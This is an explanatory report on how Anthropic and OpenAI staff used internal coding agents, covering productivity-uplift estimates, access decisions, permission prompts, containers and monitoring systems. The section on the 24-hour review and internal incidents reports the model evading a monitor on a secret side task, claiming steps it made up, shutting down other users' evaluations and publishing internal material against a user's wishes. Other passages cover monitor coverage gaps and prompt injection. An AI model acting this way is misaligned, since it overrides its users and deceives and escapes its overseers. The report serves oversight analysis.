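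Outsiders can run one such check on OpenAI because the code for the Codex harness is public. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examined 7,524 merged pull requests, focusing on 41 core contributors. It used three language models to estimate how long each change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, then added up the hours for each person and day. The share of these daily totals above 24 hours rose from 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to 8% a year later.

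The 2% represents only two days, since the repository was new, but the share stayed near 1% for the rest of 2025 and rose to 5% in early 2026. About 75% of the days in the second quarter of 2026 still contained less than 12 hours of such work. Epoch AI treats its estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently. The estimates also varied among the three models, and for the median pull request the highest was 2.5 times the lowest.

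### From code to research

In July 2026 Kwa published an analysis of what eight times as much code would mean for Anthropic's research. METR hosted it as his own opinion, and some of his colleagues disagreed with it. He wanted to estimate researcher uplift, the factor by which AI raises a researcher's total useful output.

Kwa started with a Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard economics formula for combining two inputs. A researcher's total output is *Y* = *C*^*β* × *N*^(1−*β*), where *C* is their output of code, *N* is their output of everything else, such as planning experiments and interpreting results, and *β* is the share of their time they spent on code before AI. He set *β* to a half, roughly the median of what people he asked thought reasonable.

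If AI multiplies code output by 8 and leaves everything else unchanged, total output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. If researchers had spent only 30% of their time on code, the factor would be 8^0.3, or about 1.9, so the result depends heavily on the choice of *β*.

Kwa's formula can give a speedup of more than double even when half of a researcher's job is not coding, because it lets extra code partly replace other work. For example, a researcher might run ten quick experiments instead of spending a week deciding which one to run. If the two kinds of work had to stay in fixed proportion, even instant coding would at most double the researcher's speed.

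Kwa then varied how easily one kind of work can replace the other, using a more general formula with an elasticity of substitution, *σ*. A *σ* of 0 means fixed proportions, and higher values mean easier replacement. Between 0.5 and 2, the uplift stays between 2.75 and 2.91. This is because the eightfold rise is already known, and the model has to explain it:

- If code and other work replace each other poorly (*σ* = 0.5), researchers move their time away from code. They could then produce eight times as much of it only if AI had made coding about 23 times faster per hour, which would free many hours for other work.
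- If they replace each other well (*σ* = 2), researchers spend 83% of their time on code, and AI needs to have made coding only about 4.8 times faster.

These effects nearly cancel out when code output has risen about eightfold. That rise rules out fixed proportions, under which code output could at most have doubled.

### Wordier and less useful code

All of this assumes that a line of code in 2026 is worth as much as a line in 2024. METR's early-2025 trial offers a rough correction. Ten of its developers completed tasks both with and without AI, and they added about 1.83 times as many lines when they could use it, with a wide uncertainty range of 1.22 to 2.57.

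If code at Anthropic became wordier by the same factor of 1.83, eight times as many lines would amount to about 4.4 times as much code (8 ÷ 1.83). The square root of 4.4 is about 2.1. Kwa also tried a version in which AI speeds up unimportant code much more than important code. It gives an uplift of about 2.3 to 2.7 without the correction for wordiness, and 1.84 to 2.08 with it.

Kwa doubts that wordier code explains most of the rise. Code per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period, and the newer models did not seem much wordier to him. But he concedes that people who no longer have time to read the code may let it become more bloated.

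Some of the extra code may also be barely useful. Kwa's colleagues at METR built a diagram of all the dependencies in a project, and redid a project's whole statistical method for a single check. If AI makes such a job 25 times faster, it can be worth doing even if doing it by hand would have been only a twenty-fifth as valuable per hour as ordinary coding. People may also write more code simply because it has become fun.

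Nate Rush, one of the colleagues who disagreed, thought these discounts could add up. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, Anthropic's engineers were producing closer to 2.5 times as much real code, which is an uplift of only 1.6 by Kwa's formula. Kwa settled on an uplift of about 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate and thought the true figure was probably above 2. His basic estimate of 2.8 also assumed that AI gives no help outside coding. If AI made the rest of the job 1.3 times as productive, that estimate would rise to 3.2.

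Kwa's argument makes an uplift below 1.5 hard to believe. His case for an uplift above 2 is weaker because it depends on the value of code that nobody outside Anthropic can inspect.

### Why progress did not double

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If they work faster without getting more chips, they end up with more experiments than they can run. Greenblatt's rough formula for the speed of AI research is (researcher speed)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45. With computing power fixed, an uplift of 2.8 in researcher speed makes research about 1.8 times as fast (2.8^0.55), and doubling the speed of research would take an uplift of about 3.5.

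The exponents are guesses. Greenblatt also considered 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible for researcher speed, which would reduce an uplift of 2.8 to 1.4 and 2.1 respectively.

Greenblatt's calculation has another step, which Kwa leaves out. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to better methods and one-third to larger training runs, and faster researchers speed up only the progress from better methods. If research goes 1.8 times faster, overall progress goes about 1.5 times faster (⅔ × 1.8 + ⅓). The table applies both steps to several estimates of uplift.

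| Assumption | Researcher uplift | Speed of research with computing power fixed | Speed of overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 times as much code, second quarter of 2026 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 5.8 times as much code, first quarter of 2026 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 8 times as much code, but 1.83 times wordier | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 2.5 times as much real code, as Rush suggested | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
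| Median answer in the March 2026 poll | 4.0 | 2.1 | 1.8 |

Anthropic's statements about its own progress fit these results. In the April card, it accepted that staff felt about four times as productive but estimated an overall multiplier below 2, because researchers need computing power to test promising ideas at scale. The best comparison for April is the first-quarter row, which gives 1.4 to 1.6. In the later Mythos 5 card, Anthropic wrote that AI's contribution was "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling" of its pace of progress, though Kwa attributes that wording to the April card.

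Anthropic seems to think researcher speed matters even less than Greenblatt does. It estimated that doubling its overall progress would take an uplift of about 40 times, roughly ten times what it had observed. If progress rises as a fixed power of uplift, the exponent is about 0.19, and an uplift of 4 would make progress only about 1.3 times as fast. Greenblatt thought an uplift of about 5 would double progress, and asked Anthropic to publish its model or let outsiders review it.

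Anthropic has an interest in this number because its safety framework treats an AI-driven doubling of progress as a sign of dangerous capability, and a figure below 2 keeps a model under that threshold. But it also gave evidence less flattering to its product. In the first weeks of internal use, staff credited Mythos Preview with several major research contributions. When Anthropic followed up, it found that each contribution was real but smaller than it had seemed or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had carried out a method that a person had specified.

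Anthropic also tracks how quickly its models improve, using an index that combines many benchmark scores. With Mythos Preview, the rate of improvement rose to between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier rate, depending on where Anthropic divided the earlier period from the later one. After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic attributed the increase to human research, but it did not publish the details. Mythos 5 then scored only slightly higher than Mythos Preview and did not move further above the old trend. It should have done so if each model were speeding up work on the next by an increasing amount.

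### What data would settle it?

Anthropic could answer most of Kwa's open questions from its own records. It could report what share of their time researchers spend on code now and what share they spent before AI. It could compare samples of features from 2024 and 2026 to see how many lines similar functions needed, which would replace a correction factor based on ten outside developers. It could report the median engineer's output alongside the mean, and how much of the new code goes into important systems.

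Greenblatt wants survey results to include the exact question, how long people spent answering it, and the views of employees who understand the different meanings of "uplift". He would prefer an outside party to run the surveys the same way at every AI company. OpenAI could make its 70% figure far more useful by stating the baseline.

The best evidence would be a new randomised trial inside one of the companies, withholding AI from some projects long enough to measure finished research rather than lines of code. It would be expensive, and METR's experience suggests staff would resist it. Anthropic already keeps internal measures that combine productivity estimates with data on usage and output. It has published some of them but says competition makes full transparency difficult.

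## Who decided when staff and the public got access?

Boris Cherny chose Claude Code's first users. According to Stellar Moments, a summary of one of his interviews, he began giving the prototype to his team after two days. The next morning he found an engineer named Robert already writing code with it, and told him it wasn't ready.

The next step was larger because it let a model run commands on employees' computers across the company. Cherny told Latent Space that "we" gave access first to the core team and then to all of Anthropic's engineers and researchers. He didn't say who approved this or whether anyone had to.

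Anthropic also let its staff use the tool for free. Cherny said a few colleagues were running up thousands of dollars a day in automated work, while Cat Wu put the average cost at about $6 a day per active user. An employee spending $2,000 a day would have used the same amount as about 330 average users. Cherny thought customers should compare the cost with an engineer's salary, since a tool that makes an engineer 50 to 70% more productive is worth a lot. The same reasoning would justify free use for staff, though he didn't give it as Anthropic's reason.

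### The launch review

Anthropic's senior leaders took part in a review of Claude Code for an outside launch in November or December 2024. Cherny told The Pragmatic Engineer that he remembered Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Mike Krieger, then the chief product officer, attending with some others. They looked at a chart showing a steep rise in staff users. In Cherny's account to Bloomberg, Amodei asked, "Hey, are you forcing engineers to use this?" Cherny replied that he had only offered them the tool and that people "vote with their feet".

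Whether managers had ordered engineers to use Claude Code mattered because the chart was Anthropic's main evidence that outsiders would want it. Usage under orders would have shown only that engineers complied. Even voluntary use was an imperfect guide to demand, because staff paid nothing. Colleagues could also pressure one another without any order from management. One colleague, for example, rejected a pull request that Cherny had written by hand.

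The account of the review comes from Cherny, who doesn't say who made the final decision or why the launch came two to four months later. Anthropic may have wanted to release the tool together with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or the debate over whether to release it may have continued into the new year.

### Should Anthropic have kept Claude Code to itself?

*How Claude Code is built* confirms that people at Anthropic disagreed about whether to release the tool or keep it internal. The argument for keeping it internal was competitive advantage. Gergely Orosz, who hosts The Pragmatic Engineer's podcast, suggested to Cherny that Anthropic had considered this because Claude Code was making its engineers much more productive. Cherny agreed but did not name anyone who had wanted to keep it internal.

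The advantage was probably small at the time, because Claude was writing very little of Anthropic's merged code, the tool ran on a public model, and OpenAI already had prototypes of its own. Keeping Claude Code private would have denied it to smaller companies and individual programmers but done little to hold back OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival.

Cherny's stated reasons for releasing Claude Code have changed somewhat. In May 2025 he told Latent Space that the team had concluded from the staff chart that outsiders should be able to try the tool, and that Anthropic wanted to learn how people use agents. In March 2026 he told The Pragmatic Engineer that the company released it "so that we can study safety in the wild". He said researchers can study a model's safety by examining and shaping the model itself, testing it in artificial situations, or watching what it does for real users. The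 last of these is possible on a large scale only after a release.

This argument is good because Anthropic's engineers were skilled, worked mostly in one company's codebase and had no reason to attack anyone with the tool. Outside users would bring unfamiliar code, careless instructions and sometimes bad intentions. But the safety explanation is also the more flattering one, and Cherny gave it most prominence a year after the launch. He did not mention revenue, although Orosz reported in September 2025 that Claude Code was earning money at an annual rate of more than $500 million. Cherny described products as something "tacked onto the side" of a research lab. Anthropic could have wanted both the revenue and the safety evidence that the release provided.

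The listener's notes in *Boris Cherny on Claude Code* make the stronger claim that staff used the tool for four or five months before release specifically to study its safety in real use. Four or five months is plausible for the few people who sat near Cherny, but the purpose is doubtful. In his earlier accounts, the tool spread, to his surprise, because colleagues found it useful. Anthropic may well have learned about safety during those months without having planned them as a study.

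### OpenAI's choices

OpenAI wanted a coding agent before Claude Code launched. Claude Code was already public when the Codex team started writing the cloud product, and this probably added to the pressure to launch. It isn't clear who chose the 16 May launch date, but the team treated it as firm enough to work through most of the night before.

Calling Codex a research preview let OpenAI release it without basic features such as image input and add them later. After a few outside companies had tested it, OpenAI opened it to only some paying customers, which would also have limited the load on its servers.

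When OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it let subscribers to paid ChatGPT plans use the model in every version of Codex. It opened access later through the API, the programming interface that lets other companies build a model into their own software. At launch, OpenAI wrote only that it was "working to safely enable API access soon".

The most likely reason for the delay is cybersecurity. OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High in that area and, for the first time, had directly trained a model to find software vulnerabilities. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the model could carry out a cyberattack from start to finish, but was taking precautions anyway. OpenAI has more control over a model inside its own product, where it designs the harness and can see how people normally use it. But the delay also helped OpenAI's business by making Codex the only place where most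 programmers could get the model, so safety may not have been the only motive.

OpenAI staff used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex before any of these customers had access to the model, but the company did not say when staff got access or who approved it.

### Mythos Preview

Anthropic has been more open about Claude Mythos Preview. *When AI builds itself* marks "internal access" to the model and its release as separate events on two charts, but does not date either in the text. The dates come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. Staff got the first early version on 24 February 2026. On 7 April, Anthropic published the card and announced that a small group of partner organisations would have access. Staff had the model for six weeks before the announcement, although some outside pilot users also tried early versions.

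Anthropic did not make Mythos Preview generally available in April, mainly because the model was so good at hacking. In tests, it found previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers and worked out how to exploit them without human help. This ability could help defenders repair software, but also help criminals break in. Anthropic therefore gave access to selected partners that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work. It said its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had not required this decision.

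Anthropic's staff kept using the model for ordinary programming and research. Its engineers now had a powerful tool that most customers couldn't buy, an arrangement the company had rejected for Claude Code. Anthropic did not cite competitive advantage as a reason for restricting the model, and the model's hacking ability is enough to explain the decision. But withholding the model gave Anthropic a larger advantage than withholding Claude Code would have, because outsiders can copy a harness much more easily than a frontier model.

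### A 24-hour review

Mythos Preview was the first model for which Anthropic held an alignment review (a check of how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend) before giving it to staff for general use. The company had noticed during training that the model was likely to be unusually capable, and worried that it might damage internal systems.

For 24 hours, Anthropic kept the model out of Claude Code and its other internal agent tools, and only a small group could test it. Specialists in alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and security ran about a dozen quick assessments at the same time. They checked whether the model would deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous abilities, and tried to get it to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys. They also gave it a week's worth of requests that staff had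 sent to coding agents, and monitored what it did.

The reviewers found no sign that the model was consistently pursuing goals of its own. It refused to steal weights or keys, even under pressure. But it was better than its predecessor at completing a secret side task without a monitoring system detecting it, and it sometimes claimed to have finished steps that it had made up. The reviewers recommended going ahead, and Anthropic's research leaders considered their findings before lifting the block.

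The review missed the worst problems, which appeared only once staff were using the model. Anthropic later counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all involving early versions. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation, and it shut down all users' similar evaluations, despite warnings to be careful. In another, the model posted internal technical material on a public web page against the user's wishes. Anthropic admitted it had not known how risky the early versions were when it first gave them to staff.

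One difficulty is that rare behaviour takes a lot of testing to find. Anthropic's standard automated audit of a finished model has 2,300 sessions. If a behaviour occurs once in 10,000 independent sessions, an audit of that size has only about a 21% chance of including it at all, and a 95% chance would require roughly 30,000 sessions. The company also found that its automated tester had difficulty imitating the long sessions in which the worst behaviour occurred, and that a 24-hour review period encouraged reviewers to look for blatant failures.

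A longer review would have eased the time pressure, but it would not have solved every problem, because, as Anthropic pointed out, limiting access to a small group also reduces the variety of work the model does, which makes some faults harder to discover. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology, called the review an important detail that others had overlooked. Anthropic said it would repeat the review for future models, with rehearsals on earlier versions and more tests inside its real agent tools.

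The decision also stayed within the company. Research leaders benefit most from getting a better model early, so they had a reason to decide against waiting.

### Did a safety body approve staff access in 2024 or 2025?

The published accounts of Claude Code and Codex contain no record of a safety body deciding when staff at either company got access in those years. The Anthropic safety staff who objected to bash commands were disputing the tool's design, and nobody has described them as having a vote on its release to colleagues.

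The Mythos Preview card is the best evidence of Anthropic's usual practice with unreleased models. Before 2026, staff could use a new version as soon as someone judged it ready, based on capability and safety tests during training. Anthropic did not say who made that judgement. The practice fits the mid-2025 report that one team's copy of Claude Code switched automatically to the latest research versions, and Cherny's recollection that he used Opus 4.5 for a while before its release.

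There is even less evidence for OpenAI, whose staff describe the early prototypes and the Sora app without naming anyone who approved access. Both companies may have held reviews that they never described, since interviews about a product rarely cover internal approvals. But the 24-hour review was Anthropic's first of its kind, so staff must have started using its earlier models without one.

### The 14-day wait

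On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced a limit on its own use of new models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI companies need to slow down enough to develop the technology safely, and described steps Anthropic was taking voluntarily. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier of capabilities, the company will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Lotz (2026) reported for Axios, in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, that Amodei saw this as a first small step towards preventing models from building better versions of themselves without human guidance.

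The wait is narrower than a ban on staff use because, as worded, it would still let employees use a new model for safety research or to work on a product such as Claude Code. It starts after training, and it's unclear from the wording whether it covers early versions that staff use during training. Anthropic will presumably decide which models advance the frontier, and Amodei called the arrangement an experiment.

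If the 14 days had started when staff got Mythos Preview on 24 February, capabilities researchers could have used it from 10 March, four weeks before the announcement to partners. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. With a 60-day wait, those researchers would have had to wait until 25 April, 18 days after the announcement.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, welcomed the idea but wanted longer waits. Lifland (2026) published the group's estimates the next day in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. If Anthropic kept the 14-day wait throughout takeoff, the period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, the full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later in the median projection, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work would arrive about four weeks later. Lifland called this "non-negligible"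 and thought practising the technique would be useful in itself.

For a wait of 60 to 90 days, the corresponding delays were about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months. That projection assumed the rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model, which Lifland considered generous. Anthropic's promise covers only models that advance the frontier, so its effect could be smaller than the 14-day projection.

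Amodei had also announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, which he called "very substantial" in such a close race. Lifland's group estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research would continue. By this measure, briefly limiting what staff do with each finished model could matter more than a longer delay to one training run.

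The mathematician Olle Häggström was much harsher. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposed that six more generations of Claude would be enough for Anthropic to lose control of its models. Six waits of 14 days would then delay this by only 84 days. The delay would be that long only if progress stopped completely during each wait, but researchers could carry on with the previous model. Häggström mainly objected that Amodei supports a longer wait but won't adopt it unless competitors have to do the same. He thinks a company that believes it may be building something catastrophic should stop, whatever its rivals do. Amodei argues in his essay that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

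## What safeguards applied to the agents that staff used?

A coding agent running with an employee's access can delete files, break a live service or damage code shared across the company. In 2025, Anthropic's main protections against this were permission prompts and human code review. OpenAI relied on an isolated container and also told users to review the code. Both companies later used AI models to check the agents' work.

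### Permission prompts

Claude Code ran on the engineer's own machine, so a destructive command from the model could do as much harm as one the engineer typed. In May 2025 Boris Cherny told Latent Space that Anthropic trained the model not to issue such commands. But he said models don't behave identically every time, so a person should still be there to catch mistakes.

The harness treated actions differently according to their risk. The model could always read files without asking, but the user decided whether it could edit files or run tests. For other actions, users could write rules that allowed or blocked any command matching a pattern. An engineer might allow "git status", which only reports what has changed in a project, but still want to approve any command that deletes a folder.

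Cherny thought the prompts on file edits were mostly useful for catching a wrong approach before the model had spent ten minutes on it. They also gave some protection against prompt injection, in which text on a web page or in a file contains instructions that the model mistakes for the user's. In his example, a web page leads the model to write malicious code to the engineer's disk.

A permission prompt protects the machine only if the user reads it, and one request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. After the launch, Anthropic added a mode that accepts edits automatically, because many users had come to trust the tool and wanted to leave it working. Cherny used this mode when Claude was writing tests.

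Claude Code's non-interactive mode has no permission prompts because nobody is there to answer them, so users list the permitted tools in advance. Cherny recommended the mode mainly for jobs that only read files, and Cat Wu advised trying a large job on one test, then ten, before scaling up. The early Slack bot that opened pull requests by itself must have worked similarly, with people checking the finished proposal rather than each command.

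### Human review

Code review protects the shared codebase from faulty changes, which an engineer can still end up with after approving every permission prompt in a session. Wu told Latent Space that whoever merged Claude's code was responsible for making it well maintained, well documented and sensibly designed, and that Claude Code was not "its own engineer" that could commit code without someone answering for it.

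This rule made it clear who was to blame for a bad change, but it could not ensure that anyone had read the change closely, especially when Cherny was merging almost nine pull requests a day.

When the podcast's hosts remarked that Claude now both wrote and reviewed code at Anthropic, Cherny replied that a human still took part in the review. He thought this was important "for ASL", meaning the AI Safety Levels in Anthropic's safety framework, which call for stricter safeguards as models gain more dangerous abilities. He also linked human review to "general, like, model alignment and safety" but did not explain further or say that the framework required it. He may have been concerned that an agent at an AI company can propose changes to the code that trains or restrains later models.

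### The Codex container

OpenAI's cloud agent needed fewer prompts because its container held only a copy of the project, so deleting everything there wouldn't affect the user's own files. At launch the agent had no internet access, which OpenAI presented as a security measure. It couldn't send a company's code to an outside website or pick up hidden instructions from one, but it also couldn't look up documentation or download a package that the setup script had missed.

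Codex at first had no internet access during a task, a protection that did not depend on anyone's attention. The block applied to all users for only 18 days, until OpenAI began letting them turn on internet access on 3 June 2025.

The container could not stop a person from merging bad code, so users still had to review the agent's work. OpenAI also trained codex-1 to refuse requests for malicious software, which guards more against malicious users than against mistakes by the agent.

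### Did staff versions have the same limits?

Neither company has said whether the versions its staff used before launch had the same limits as the public ones.

Anthropic's team added permission prompts only after safety staff objected to bash commands, so the copies that Cherny gave to people sitting near him may not have had them. The version released more widely to staff in November 2024 probably did, because the team had to settle the objection before giving the tool to the whole company, but no published account gives a date for the change. Anthropic has not said whether employees could turn the prompts off.

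OpenAI's launch post described the container and the lack of internet access as features of the released product. The engineers who have discussed earlier versions mention a virtual sandbox for one prototype but not whether it had network access. Staff who tested the cloud agent in April or May 2025 probably used the same container system as customers, because the team had built it for both training and the product. The network restrictions are less likely to have all been in place from the first day of testing.

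Staff agents later had access that no customer's agent had. By March 2026, OpenAI's internal agents could use some company systems and read the documentation and code behind the company's safeguards, according to *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026). The same permission prompt protects against much greater harm in that setting, which is why OpenAI monitored its staff's agents closely.

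### OpenAI's monitoring

OpenAI made its monitoring system public in March 2026, when it had been running for five months. So it must have started around October 2025, about five months after Codex launched.

A monitor built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking model reviews the whole conversation between an employee and an agent within 30 minutes of the session ending. It reads the employee's messages, the commands the agent ran, their output, and the agent's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out before acting. The monitor looks for actions that don't fit what the employee wanted or that break the company's security rules. It gives each suspicious case a category and a severity level, then passes it to people to investigate. Staff see only the flagged conversations, which gives everyone else some privacy.

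In those five months, about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them during deliberate tests. No real conversation triggered the most serious kind of alert.

OpenAI said that less than 0.1% of its internal coding traffic was outside its monitoring system, mostly in custom or local setups. The system had monitored tens of millions of agent runs. If the number was 20 million, up to about 20,000 more could have gone unmonitored. Those runs aren't necessarily typical, because agents in custom setups may have access to different things.

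The monitor's delay is a more basic limit. If an agent makes a serious mistake in the first minute of a four-hour session, the monitor may not report it until four and a half hours later. That is soon enough to undo a bad code change but too late to stop a leak. OpenAI hopes a faster version will eventually check actions before they happen.

OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure what share of problems the monitor misses in real traffic. Tarre reports that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, but OpenAI did not say how many there were. If there were ten, a monitor that misses one case in ten would still have about a 35% chance of flagging them all (0.9¹⁰). Employees also report only what they notice, and a subtle problem is likely to escape both them and the monitor.

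In October 2026, the outside group METR estimated that only about 75% to 94% of OpenAI's internal agent traffic was eligible for monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). The remaining 6% to 25% is at least 60 times the share that OpenAI had said in March was outside the system.

The two figures measure slightly different things. OpenAI's figure was for coding agents, while METR counted agent traffic from models at least as powerful as GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released after its March announcement. Coverage may have fallen as staff adopted new models and ways of running them, or OpenAI may have left some kinds of use out of its total. METR's estimate is the better guide to the autumn of 2026, because it is more recent and comes from an organisation that wasn't assessing its own system. The 99.9% figure is best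 read as OpenAI's own description of its standard coding setups in March.

### Anthropic's automated reviewer

By June 2026, an automated Claude reviewer was checking proposed changes to Anthropic's codebase for bugs, security flaws and other defects before engineers could merge them. In May 2025, Cherny had described a smaller check on Claude Code's own codebase, in which Claude corrected spelling mistakes and comments that didn't match the code, then added the corrections to the pull request.

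In Anthropic's test on old changes, the newer reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents. Anthropic's engineers and any checks in place at the time had missed these bugs, so catching a third is a real improvement.

Anthropic did not report how many false alarms the reviewer raised. A reviewer that flags nearly everything would also catch many bugs, but engineers would soon learn to ignore it. Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code, so one copy often reviews another's work and may share its misunderstandings.

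The increase in code could also outweigh the benefit of the automated reviewer. For example, if 30 bugs used to get past human review in a given period and the automated reviewer would have caught ten of them, 20 would have remained. Code per engineer has risen eightfold since 2024. If the number of bugs per line and the quality of human review stayed the same, 240 bugs would now get past the engineers in the same period, and 160 of those would get past the automated reviewer too. The real number could be lower if Claude's code has become more reliable, or higher if people have less time to read it. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't keep up with Claude.

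### Anthropic's internal monitoring

Anthropic first published an account of how it guards against its own agents in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which assessed the models the company had deployed as of summer 2025. The report rated the risk that a model's own misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) confirms that the assessment covered use inside the company as well as outside. A similar, later report on Claude Opus 4.6, which METR (2026) reviewed in March 2026, described Anthropic's security and monitoring safeguards.

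METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The pilot gave outsiders a rare chance to examine staff use of agents at several companies at once.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has an appendix on monitoring staff use. The appendix separates checks that run after an agent has acted from measures that can block an action. The blocking measures include pull request reviews, sandboxes, and classifiers that screen an agent's actions. The assessment covers Claude Mythos 5 and a model called only "Model 2", which was then available only inside the company.

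Anthropic argues that catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour is more likely to come from its own use of its models than from customers' use. This is plausible, because the company's own agents work close to its training systems and its most sensitive code. Anthropic thinks its safeguards would "likely" prevent a catastrophe if people could still reverse the harm. It considers this only "somewhat likely" if a model had severe misalignment that nobody knew about and that affected everything it did.

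At Anthropic, only about half of the tokens that passed through its agent harnesses reached a monitor that checks both the request and the model's reply. After a further stage removed false alarms, researchers read about 50 cases a week. OpenAI had a similar rate of moderate alerts, although the two companies may use quite different thresholds for an alert. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, says the report disclosed an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

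At the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced improvements to the company's containment and monitoring systems. The improvements followed incidents during cybersecurity evaluations, some run by outside organisations, not during staff's ordinary coding.

### METR's judgement

On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed the August report's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause such harm. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

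METR's reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk. After reading examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

If the risk is low mainly because the models have limited ability, it will rise as they improve unless the safeguards improve too. Anthropic's conclusion about July could therefore be right, but that wouldn't be much reassurance about its next model.

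Jurkovic and colleagues describe METR's review as relatively lightweight. They based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they did not inspect the monitoring system for this purpose. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it, but it removed nothing. METR made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but did not change its conclusions. Anthropic could have used its veto to bury criticism, so publication counts in its favour.

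Anthropic does not appear to have published a separate reply. Five days before the review came out, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started receiving "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic said it couldn't publish all the relevant evidence because some was commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors, so it wanted outside evaluators to examine it. The new access addresses the main weakness of METR's review, but Jurkovic and colleagues had agreed to do their work before the announcement and didn't benefit from that access.

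### How long did each safeguard take to become public?

For Claude Code, the table counts from November 2024, when most of Anthropic's engineers got the tool, and for Codex from spring 2025, when OpenAI built the cloud agent.

| Safeguard | When the public could learn of it | How long staff had used the tool by then |
|---|---|---|
| Permission prompts in Claude Code | 24 February 2025, with the public release | About 3 months |
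| Codex container without internet access | 16 May 2025, in the launch post | Less than 7 weeks |
| Human review of Claude's code at Anthropic | May 2025, in Cherny and Wu's interview | About 6 months |
| Monitoring of staff use at OpenAI | March 2026 | 10 to 12 months |
| Monitoring of staff use at Anthropic | March 2026 at the latest | At most about 16 months |
| Automated Claude review of code changes at Anthropic | June 2026 | About 19 months |

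The safeguards that customers also used became public when the products launched, but those that applied only inside the companies became public much later. Customers could not have discovered these internal safeguards by using the tools.

Some safeguards were in use well before the companies described them. OpenAI described its monitor 10 to 12 months after staff began using the cloud agent, but the monitor had already been running for about five months, so staff used the agent without this monitor for roughly five to seven months. The equivalent period at Anthropic is unknown because the company has not said when it began monitoring Claude Code sessions or using the automated reviewer on its engineers' changes.

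## Did safety frameworks and laws cover use before launch?

When Anthropic's engineers got Claude Code in November 2024, the company's safety framework applied to staff use, but it did not require a new test whenever staff put a public model into a new harness. OpenAI's framework at the time excluded staff use from its definition of deployment. Its replacement, in April 2025, covered some agents that only staff could use. California's AI safety law took effect in January 2026, after both products had launched.

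The companies wrote and interpreted these frameworks themselves. The frameworks also covered only catastrophes, such as an AI-assisted biological attack, so neither company would have breached its framework if an agent had deleted an engineer's files.

### Anthropic's policy in 2024 and early 2025

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) was in force from 15 October 2024 until the end of March 2025, so the same version applied at the staff release and the public launch. Its deployment standards covered use by customers and "internal users (i.e., our employees)".

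The safeguards a model needed depended on its abilities. All of Anthropic's models at the time needed only the basic level, ASL-2, which included a usage policy, training to refuse harmful requests and automated detection of misuse. A model needed stronger protection if it could significantly help someone with basic scientific training build a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, or do the whole job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.

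Anthropic had to run a full assessment when a model became "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully assessed. That meant either a fourfold rise in effective compute (the performance gain expected from training with four times as much computing power) or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and in techniques for getting more out of a model. In a footnote, Anthropic counted "agent scaffolding", another term for a harness, among those techniques. If a model met neither condition, "no further testing is necessary".

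Claude Code could not trigger the compute test, because Anthropic measured effective compute on the pretrained model, which Claude Code did not change. It did count towards the six months, but Anthropic measured those by the calendar because it could not yet estimate how much such improvements added. The size of an improvement therefore did not affect when the next assessment was due, even if the improvement was a tool that let the model run commands on an engineer's computer.

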